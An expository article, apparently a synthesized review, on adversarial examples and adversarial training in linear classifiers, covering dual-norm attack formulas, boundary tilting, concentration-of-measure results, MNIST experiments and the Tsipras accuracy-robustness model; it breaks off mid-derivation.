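# Adversarial training in linear models and the geometry of decision boundaries in high dimensions

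## Linear classifiers, small attacks and what adversarial training minimises

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are in image recognition, where a change too faint for people to notice can make a neural network mistake one object for another. The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training input with the worst slightly changed version an attacker could make, keeps the correct label, and fits the model to the result.

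Most research on both subjects concerns deep neural networks, but the weakness does not depend on depth. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear classifier also has adversarial examples if its inputs have enough coordinates. Linear classifiers are also much easier to analyse, because the worst attack on one and the quantity that adversarial training minimises both have exact formulas. Researchers therefore use linear models to work out how adversarial training moves a decision boundary and how much this reduces ordinary accuracy.

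### The boundary and the distance to it

A linear classifier takes an input x of d numbers, such as the brightness of d pixels. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. If w is the vector of weights, the resulting score is w·x + b. The classifier predicts the class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label y is also +1 or −1, the prediction is right exactly when y(w·x + b) is positive. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both produce such classifiers and differ only in how they compute w and b.

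The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary because, if p and q both lie on it, then w·p and w·q both equal −b, so w·(p − q) = 0.

It follows that the shortest path from an input to the boundary runs along w. A step of length t in that direction changes the score by t‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length of w. Bringing the score to zero therefore takes a step of length

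|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

For a correctly classified input, this distance is the margin. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but does not move the boundary, so a high score is not evidence that an input is safe from small attacks unless the score is divided by the length of w.

A perturbed input is an adversarial example only if the classifier's prediction changes and the true class does not, so a small margin is not enough. Petersen and Zech (2025) show in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that, when the true labels also follow a linear rule, an adversarial example exists whenever a correctly classified input lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. An adversarial example can also exist when the input is closer to the true boundary, if the weight vectors of the classifier and the true rule point in sufficiently different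 directions.

### The worst perturbation

An attack adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the attack budget ε limits the size of δ under a chosen norm. In an ℓ2 attack, δ has Euclidean length at most ε. In an ℓ∞ attack, each coordinate changes by at most ε, so the attacker may shift every pixel by that amount at once.

The perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the input. To reduce y(w·x + b) as much as possible, the attacker looks for the δ that makes y(w·δ) most negative.

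For an ℓ2 attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds |w·δ| by ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ is parallel to w. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, which moves the input straight towards the boundary and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂.

For an ℓ∞ attack, w·δ is a sum of terms w_jδ_j, so the attacker can choose each δ_j separately. The best choice is δ_j = −yε sign(w_j), which lowers the score by ε|w_j| for each coordinate and by ε‖w‖₁ in total, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues built their fast gradient sign method on this step. The method is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for a network, where it replaces w with the gradient of the loss.

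Both results are instances of the rule that an attack with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define this norm as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. For a general ℓp attack, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) obtains the drop ε‖w‖_q from Hölder's inequality, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, let the budget vary with direction according to a positive definite matrix Σ, and the drop becomes ε√(wᵀΣw).

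The distance formula generalises in the same way. The margin of a correctly classified input, measured in the norm of the attack, is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗, and the attack moves the input to the boundary once ε reaches that value.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5) a score of 3 + 2 = 5, which is correct for the label +1. The Euclidean length of w is 5 and the sum of its absolute weights is 7, so the input's distance from the boundary is 5/5 = 1 in the ℓ2 norm and 5/7 ≈ 0.71 in the ℓ∞ norm. With a budget of 0.8, the worst ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.48, −0.64), which moves the input to (0.52, −0.14). The score there is 1, so the prediction is still correct. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is (−0.8, −0.8), which moves the input to (0.2, −0.3). The score there is −0.6, so the prediction is wrong. The ℓ∞ attack succeeds because the same budget allows a longer perturbation,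 with a Euclidean length of about 1.13.

### The loss in closed form

Ordinary training picks w and b to minimise the average loss g(y(w·x + b)) over the n training inputs. The function g is convex and decreasing, so a confident correct score gives a small loss. Logistic regression uses g(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual formulation as a min-max problem. The inner maximisation finds, for each input, the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation chooses the model parameters that minimise the average of these losses.

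In a linear classifier the inner problem disappears. Since g is decreasing, the highest loss occurs at the lowest score the attacker can reach, and that score is y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average over the training set of

g( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗ ).

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) states this equivalence for any smooth, convex, non-increasing loss. For logistic regression without the constant b, under ℓ∞ attacks, the loss on one input is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)). *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses this form. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the formula in 2014, but their printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which is correct only for the positive class.

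The term ε‖w‖∗ resembles the penalties on large weights that the lasso and ridge regression add to the loss, but it sits inside g. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that its effect can therefore fade once the model classifies an input correctly by a large margin, because the logistic loss is almost flat there. A penalty outside the loss does not fade in this way. They added that the fading is not guaranteed, and that adversarial training will make a model that already underfits underfit more.

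The example above shows how the term can rotate a boundary. With w = (3, 4), the logistic loss on the input is about 0.007 before any attack, 0.31 after the ℓ2 attack and 1.04 after the ℓ∞ attack. The weight vector w = (5, 0) gives the same score of 5 and has the same Euclidean length, so the input is at the same Euclidean distance from the boundary and the ℓ2 adversarial loss is again 0.31. But its absolute weights sum to 5 instead of 7, so the ℓ∞ attack now leaves a score of 1, and the loss falls from 1.04 to 0.31. On this one input, the two weight vectors are equally good under ℓ2 adversarial training, while ℓ∞ adversarial training gives a clearly lower loss for (5, 0), whose boundary is vertical because the second coordinate has zero weight.

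If the budget ε is at least as large as the norm of every training input, then y(w·x) never exceeds ε‖w‖∗, so no weight vector can do better than w = 0. Only the constant b remains, and the model predicts the more common label everywhere. Faghri and colleagues describe this outcome for very large ε and count the need to choose ε in advance as a drawback of adversarial training. They revisit an alternative from robust optimisation that finds the largest ε at which every training input is still classified correctly under attack. It requires separable data, meaning that some hyperplane classifies the whole training set correctly. On such data the most robust classifier is also the one with the largest margin. When w and b are scaled so that the smallest score y(w·x + b) on the training set equals 1, the margin is 1/‖w‖∗, so this classifier also has the smallest ‖w‖∗ among those that give every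 training input a score of at least 1.

### Why the problem is convex here and not in networks

For any fixed perturbation, the loss of a linear classifier is convex in w and b. The adversarial loss is the maximum of these losses over all allowed perturbations, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The min-max problem of adversarial training is therefore a convex minimisation in w and b. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Under ℓ∞ attacks the objective is not smooth, because ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight equals zero.

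Convex problems can still be slow to solve. Ribeiro and colleagues used ℓ∞ adversarial training on a regression problem with the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. A general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day, while the solver they designed for the problem took less than five minutes.

In a deep network the score is linear in neither the input nor the weights, so both halves of the argument fail. The inner problem is non-concave and the outer problem is non-convex. Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst perturbation by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then moves the input back into the allowed region if it has left. Runs from many random starting points ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. This is good evidence that the attack finds nearly the worst case, but it doesn't rule out an isolated perturbation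 that is much worse.

The geometry also differs, because a network's boundary is curved. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training increases the distance from inputs to the boundary and reduces the boundary's curvature. Some of the linear theory still holds locally, because networks built from rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input, are linear on each of many small regions. Petersen and Zech show that the distance formula still applies, with the gradient in place of w, as long as the perturbed input stays in the same region.

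### Standard, robust and boundary error

A classifier's standard error is the share of unmodified inputs it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong after each input receives the worst allowed perturbation. The attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so robust error is at least as large as standard error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, named the difference between them the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attack budget of the boundary. Hence

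robust error = standard error + boundary error.

For a linear classifier, standard, boundary and robust error all depend on one number per input, y(w·x + b). An input counts towards standard error if this number is zero or less, and towards boundary error if it is above zero but no higher than ε‖w‖∗. The vulnerable inputs lie in a slab of width ε on the correct side of the hyperplane. Adversarial training can increase standard error to leave fewer inputs in this slab.

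Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case of this trade-off. They spread inputs evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, cut the interval into strips of width ε and gave neighbouring strips opposite labels. A classifier that follows the strips has no standard error, but every input lies within ε of a change of label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The strip-following classifier is far from linear, and real data rarely alternate like this, so the example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict but doesn't show how often they do.

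These errors count mistakes. Training minimises a loss instead, because minimising the number of mistakes directly is computationally intractable in general, even without an attacker. Faghri and colleagues note that the average loss can be lower for a model that misclassifies one training input and is very confident on the rest than for a model that classifies all of them correctly with low confidence. A lower adversarial loss therefore does not always mean a lower robust error.

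### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The account so far treats the weights as a whole. Another way to describe a classifier is by the patterns in the data it relies on, or its features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

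A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if the average of y·f(x) is at least ρ, meaning that f is correlated with the label y. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the average of y·f(x + δ) is at least γ when an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each input. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0. Such a feature helps a classifier on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can perturb the inputs so that it misleads the classifier.

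The usefulness of a linear feature f(x) = u·x, with the data centred at zero, is the average of y(u·x), and the worst attack subtracts ε‖u‖∗ from that average. Tanner and colleagues use the same two quantities, up to scaling, to measure usefulness and robustness in their model. For example, a coordinate whose average value is 0.1 in the positive class and −0.1 in the negative class is useful. It is non-robust under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, because the attacker can reverse the averages, but robust under a budget of 0.05. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the norm and budget.

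Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits some features that do not match the intended idea. Suppose the first coordinate averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and the second is pure noise. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the first coordinate alone is robust, because 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is still positive. The sum of the two coordinates is just as correlated with the label before scaling, but the attacker can shift both by 0.6, which gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although the noisy coordinate carries no information. They argue that such features could not explain their experiments, in which classifiers learned from adversarial perturbations alone and still did well on ordinary test images.

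### What it means for the dimension to grow

Comparing claims about adversarial examples in high dimensions requires care with the attack budget. An ℓ∞ attack that moves all d coordinates by ε has a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of ε√d. With 784 coordinates, one per pixel of a 28-by-28 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 permits an ℓ2 length of up to 7. If the ℓ∞ budget stays fixed as d grows, the attacker's ℓ2 budget grows in proportion to √d.

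The phrase "as the dimension grows" also has three different meanings in this literature.

In some analyses, the data distribution is known exactly and the goal is to find how well the best possible classifier can do as d grows. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses such a benchmark, the lowest robust error any classifier could reach with full knowledge of the distribution. Kumano writes the ℓ2 budget as ε√d and requires it to stay below the length of the class mean, since a stronger attacker could completely cancel the difference between the classes. If every coordinate of the mean equals m, its length is m√d, and the condition becomes ε < m in any dimension.

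Other analyses let d and the number of training examples n grow together, holding the sample ratio α = n/d fixed. Because the number of weights grows with the amount of data, the error in estimating them need not vanish, but most of the randomness does. Tanner and colleagues prove that standard and boundary error converge to deterministic values, which they compute from a system of eight equations. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies training that uses each example once and finds that the adversarial loss follows a predictable curve more closely as d increases.

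Finally, d can far exceed n. Ribeiro and colleagues point to genetics and computational biology, where a study may record many thousands of features on a few hundred subjects. If the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least n, then for any labelling of them, even a random one, there is a hyperplane that fits it. Training error then no longer distinguishes a good boundary from a bad one, and the boundary that training produces depends on the optimisation method, the penalty and the attack budget.

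## Handwritten threes and sevens: does adding pixels make a classifier easier to fool?

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness of linear classifiers to the number of input coordinates. If the d weights have average absolute size m, the drop of ε‖w‖₁ that an ℓ∞ attack causes equals εmd. The drop grows in proportion to d while the budget for each coordinate stays the same, so many changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the score. Their example was a digital image with 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference in brightness below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not respond to a perturbation smaller than that, but the score of a linear classifier with enough input pixels may still change substantially.

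The test case came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits stored as 28-by-28 greyscale images. A logistic regression model trained to tell threes from sevens misclassified 1.6% of unmodified test digits. It misclassified 99% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, which can change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are easy to see, so the experiment does not show that imperceptible changes are enough to fool the model. The limit is still reasonable, because almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or background and people can easily read the attacked digits.

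### Adversarial training and weight decay on the same digits

Goodfellow and colleagues considered ℓ1 weight decay more pessimistic than adversarial training because its penalty on ‖w‖₁ is added outside the loss and does not fade as margins grow. Their evidence came from maxout networks, a type of neural network, trained on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but brought no benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report a weight-decay result for the logistic regression model.

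Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) made the missing comparison in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. The first row below is the original result, and the other rows are theirs.

| Training of the threes-and-sevens model | Standard error | Robust error (ℓ∞, ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6% | 99% |
| ℓ2 weight decay, starting from the difference between the average three and the average seven | 4% | 59% |
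| Strong ℓ2 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| Strong ℓ1 weight decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

All four defences raised standard error by about the same amount, and adversarial training gave the lowest robust error. An ℓ1 penalty ten times stronger than the one in the table brought robust error down to 25%. Adversarial training and the ℓ1 penalty behave alike here because the penalty inside the adversarial loss did not fade, although Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested it might. With ε = 0.25, the model rarely became confident enough to reach the flat part of the logistic loss. On the steep part, the loss is nearly linear, so a penalty inside it has almost the same effect as one added outside.

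Galloway and colleagues nevertheless preferred ℓ2 weight decay, because adversarial training had concentrated the weights on a few pixels. An attacker who may change only a handful of pixels, but by any amount, does the most damage by changing pixels with large weights. This attack quickly reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, although the undefended model withstood it. The ℓ2 model was moderately robust to both this attack and the ℓ∞ attack. The result shows that the gain from adversarial training depends on the norm used to limit the attack, but it does not count against adversarial training as a defence against the ℓ∞ attack it was designed for.

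### The score grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the εmd argument leaves out the score, w·x. If the added pixels and their weights resemble the old ones, the score also grows in proportion to d, so the ℓ∞ margin, which is the score divided by ‖w‖₁, stays the same.

To test this, they enlarged the threes and sevens from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplies the dimension by 51, and added slight random noise to the images at both sizes. A linear support vector machine (SVM) misclassified 2.7% of test digits at either size. The ℓ2 norm of the perturbation needed to make it misclassify 99% of them grew from 4.6 to about 31, a factor of 6.7, while the images became 7.1 times wider. Dividing each norm by √d, where d is the number of pixels, gives a typical change per pixel of 0.16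 at the small size and 0.155 at the large one, and the attacked digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

The calculation is exact if each pixel becomes a b×b block of identical pixels. Splitting every weight equally among the b² copies preserves all scores and the sum of absolute weights, but divides the Euclidean length of w by b. The ℓ∞ margin is therefore unchanged, and the ℓ2 margin is b times larger. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes a related objection for a fixed ℓ∞ budget, pointing out that the budget an attacker needs depends on the input's distance from the boundary and that a small one may not be enough.

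Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the copying result to all classifiers. They proved that ℓ2 adversarial examples of size ε are unavoidable on the original digits if and only if examples of size bε are unavoidable on the enlarged ones. Yet neural networks trained in the ordinary way on enlarged digits became easier to fool as the resolution rose. With adversarial training, each doubling of image width doubled the perturbation the networks could withstand, consistent with the theorem. The data therefore allowed a more robust boundary, and the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability came from their training.

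Tanay and Griffin also constructed a high-dimensional problem with no adversarial examples. Their images had 100×100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Moving an image from the black class to the boundary means turning its whole right half mid-grey, a change of 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixels. A person would also place that image between the two classes. A second change of the same size produces a genuine member of the other class. A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions therefore need not have adversarial examples, although this problem is far simpler than any real image task.

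### Tilting the boundary

The half-noise classifier coincides with the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary lies midway between the two class means and perpendicular to the line joining them. Tanay and Griffin took this boundary as their reference and described any other linear classifier by its deviation angle, the angle between its weight vector and the nearest-centroid one. If a boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, each mean lies at a distance from it of

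½ × (distance between the means) × cos(deviation angle).

The distance from a typical input to the decision boundary is greatest when the deviation angle is zero. It falls to half that maximum at 60 degrees and to about 9% of it at 85 degrees, so when the angle is large, a short perturbation can move a typical input across the boundary.

A boundary can turn this far without affecting accuracy if the data hardly vary in some direction. Suppose each image has two coordinates and the second is always zero. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 10) then give every image the same score, so no test on unmodified images could distinguish the two classifiers. But the second vector is about ten times longer, which makes every ℓ2 margin about ten times smaller.

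Tanay and Griffin called this mechanism boundary tilting and showed that it can occur when the variance along the tilt direction is low but not zero. In one of their examples, the data follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the predictions but shrinks the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

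Whether training produces such boundaries depends on regularisation, meaning how strongly training favours small weights over fitting every example. Tanay and Griffin trained the SVM on threes and sevens at seven levels of regularisation. At the strongest level, the weight vector was 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction, and at the weakest it was 83 degrees away. As regularisation weakened to an intermediate level, the boundary turned mainly along directions in which the digits vary a lot, and the larger deviation angle reduced test error to its minimum. With still weaker regularisation, the boundary turned along low-variance directions, and training error approached zero while test error rose. The perturbations that fooled these weakly regularised classifiers were faint and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

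The contrast was sharper when Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, which any classifier must get wrong half the time. A regularised SVM stayed within 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid direction. An SVM forced to classify every training image correctly, including the pure noise, turned 87 degrees away from that direction and became vulnerable to barely visible perturbations.

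They concluded that strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, but another of their experiments fits that conclusion less well. Rescaling every pixel to the same variance before training cut the test error on threes and sevens to 1.2%, but the deviation angle was still 86 degrees. Rescaling had amplified pixels near the edge of the image that hardly vary, and the SVM gave them large weights. A classifier can therefore have good test accuracy and still have a strongly tilted boundary, and a penalty on the weights prevents tilting only if it is applied in the same coordinates as the attack.

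Adversarial training meets that condition by construction. If the data do not vary in some direction, a weight on that direction adds nothing to any score but increases the ℓ2 attack term ε‖w‖₂, so ℓ2 adversarial training removes it. If the data do vary in that direction, removing the weight may reduce accuracy, and the best boundary is a compromise that has an exact formula for some Gaussian classes. The nearest-centroid boundary is also not always the most robust, especially under ℓ∞ attacks, whose effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights rather than their Euclidean length.

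### Why random noise does less harm than an attack

A small adversarial perturbation can fool a classifier that much longer random noise barely affects. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Its length is close to σ√d when d is large. But only its component along the weight vector w changes the score, because the rest moves the input parallel to the decision boundary. The component along w has standard deviation σ for any d.

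This gives an exact relation between the error rate in noise and the distance to the boundary. If Gaussian noise pushes an input across a flat boundary with probability 1%, the boundary must be 2.33σ away, because a Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example σ = 0.1, which puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. A typical noise vector in three dimensions is shorter than that, with length 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, its length is 5.54, more than twenty times the distance to the boundary. The boundary stays at the same distance as the dimension increases, while the noise gets longer almost entirely in directions parallel to the boundary.

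*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derived how much longer random noise must be than the shortest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction. In d dimensions, the factor is about √d. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the same result and added an intermediate case, in which the attacker may choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The factor is then about √(d/m), so an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

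The same gap appears under an ℓ∞ budget. Shifts of ±ε with random signs mostly cancel, so they change the score by about ε‖w‖₂ instead of ε‖w‖₁. With 784 equal weights, ε‖w‖₁ is 28 times as large as ε‖w‖₂. Training on random noise is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training. A maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random shifts of ±ε misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained one.

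Ford and colleagues tested whether the relation for flat boundaries also describes neural networks. For several image classifiers, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and searched for the nearest adversarial example. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with a boundary farther away than predicted. Adversarial training also increased the amount of random noise the network could tolerate.

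### Concentration of measure

These calculations assume a flat boundary, but a similar limit applies to curved ones if the inputs are Gaussian. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that if a classifier's errors make up 1% of the distribution, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The errors are farthest from typical inputs when they fill one side of a hyperplane, so a linear boundary is the most robust by this measure for a given error rate.

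Such results are examples of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all the probability lies within a short distance of any set that contains a sizeable share of it. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They proved that, for a fixed error rate in d dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most of order 1/√d. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that distance is about 0.10. Much lower error rates increase it surprisingly little. One of their networks made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25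 apart.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes two more general results from 2018. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any imperfect classifier on any sufficiently concentrated distribution. Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved that they arise for every classifier when a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise. Many arguments of this kind start from a classifier's existing mistakes, so they do not apply to a classifier that makes none, as *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes.

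Shafahi and colleagues removed that restriction for images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, which form a d-dimensional cube. Let U be the highest density of a class, relative to an even spread over the cube, and suppose that the classifier assigns no more than half the cube to that class. A random member of the class is then either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of another predicted class with probability at least

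1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This is the formula Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, with a misprint corrected. For a class that fills half the cube evenly, U equals 2, and the probability is 98.6% at ε = 1. A distance of 1 is short compared with the cube's diagonal, which has length √d, or 28 for an MNIST-sized image. The theorem gives much weaker guarantees for ℓ∞ attacks.

The guarantee then depends on U. Real images do not fill the cube evenly, because neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations of pixel values look like static. If a class occupies a tiny volume, U is enormous and the formula can give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that U grows when digits are enlarged by copying pixels, and that this growth exactly cancels the effect of the higher dimension. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs,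 which have almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072). Classifiers were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume that natural image classes occupy, using pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures grouped by the program that made them. They fitted a box around each class and recorded its volume per dimension on a logarithmic scale where higher values mean smaller volumes. For the seeds, this value rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96. With values like these, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee at the small perturbations that matter in practice.

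Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to find. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 neural networks, many with defences such as adversarial training, on the three collections at resolutions from 64×64 to 400×400. They took the most robust network at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of images. From the lowest resolution to the highest, this change shrank about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated pictures. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation still grew, by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3, but the width of the images grew by a factor of 6.25. On Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, the length had grown almost in proportion to the width.

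### What the added pixels contain

These results don't conflict if we separate the added coordinates by what information they carry. Suppose a linear classifier uses a single coordinate, with a weight of 1, that averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. A typical input then has a margin of 1 in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm.

Suppose first that the new coordinates repeat the old signal. With 100 copies of equal weight, the ℓ∞ margin is still 1 and the ℓ2 margin rises to 10. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount gains nothing from the extra pixels, as Tanay and Griffin found when they enlarged the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues correctly calculated that the attack lowers the score by εmd, but the score itself has grown by the same factor as the drop.

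Coordinates of pure noise are also harmless if their weights are zero, as in the left half of the half-noise images, but a finite training set rarely gives weights of exactly zero. Suppose that 10,000 noise coordinates, each with variance 1, receive weights of ±0.001. They add random variation with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to a score that averages 1, so accuracy barely falls. The ℓ2 margin also barely changes. But the sum of absolute weights rises from 1 to 11, and the ℓ∞ margin falls from 1 to 0.09. The εmd argument applies fully, because the attack grows with the number of coordinates and the score does not. ℓ∞ adversarial training penalises exactly this sum, so it strongly favours pushing the stray weights to zero, which barely affects accuracy. If the noise has very low variance, much larger stray weights can have equally little effect on accuracy, and the boundary then tilts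 enough to shrink the ℓ2 margin as well.

Higher resolution can also add weak signal, such as fine texture that differs slightly between classes. In the 2026 experiments, the 400×400 photographs contained real detail that the smaller versions lacked. Vulnerability rose most for the AI-generated pictures, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that classifiers depend on weaker cues. They leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the design of neural networks. In a linear model, thousands of weak coordinates can together help a great deal with classification, but each is a non-robust feature if the ℓ∞ budget exceeds its average value. Setting their weights to zero removes the vulnerability, as it does for noise, but also discards information about the label.

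## One reliable feature and thousands of weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a data model that combines such weak coordinates with a single strong one, so a classifier can rely on either. They used this model to prove that on some data no classifier, linear or not, can be both highly accurate and robust to small ℓ∞ attacks.

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, and all features are independent given the label. The examples below use p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. With these values, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance.

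### Why averaging works and why it fails under attack

The average of the weak features is also Gaussian, with the same mean, ηy, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d, or 0.01. The mean lies η√d = 3 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the wrong sign only when noise moves it more than 3 standard deviations toward zero. This happens 0.13% of the time, which gives a standard error of 0.13% and a standard accuracy of 99.87%. Accuracy depends only on the product η√d, so it stays the same if η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With a million weak features, η = 0.003 is enough.

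An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This shifts the mean of their average to −0.03y without changing its standard deviation. The mean is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and robust accuracy is 0.13%. The change to each feature is tiny compared with its noise. The reliable feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because no budget below 1 can reverse the sign of a feature that equals +1 or −1.

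These results depend heavily on the norm. The attack has a Euclidean length of 0.06 × 100 = 6, and with η = 3/√d this length is the same in any dimension. In ℓ2 distance, a typical input is 3 from the boundary of the averaging classifier but only 1 from the boundary x₁ = 0. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1, the averaging classifier would have 97.7% robust accuracy, and the classifier that uses x₁ alone would have 0%.

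### The cap on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

against ℓ∞ attacks with ε ≥ 2η. The proof considers only the attack that subtracts 2ηy from each weak feature. This attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class, and it leaves x₁ alone.

On unmodified inputs the weak features follow the true class, so they conflict with x₁ only when x₁ is wrong, which is 5% of the time. On attacked inputs they follow the wrong class, so they conflict with x₁ whenever x₁ is right, which is 95% of the time. Let B be the probability that the classifier sides with x₁ in a conflict, and let A be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree. Then

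standard error = pA + (1 − p)B,

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)A + pB.

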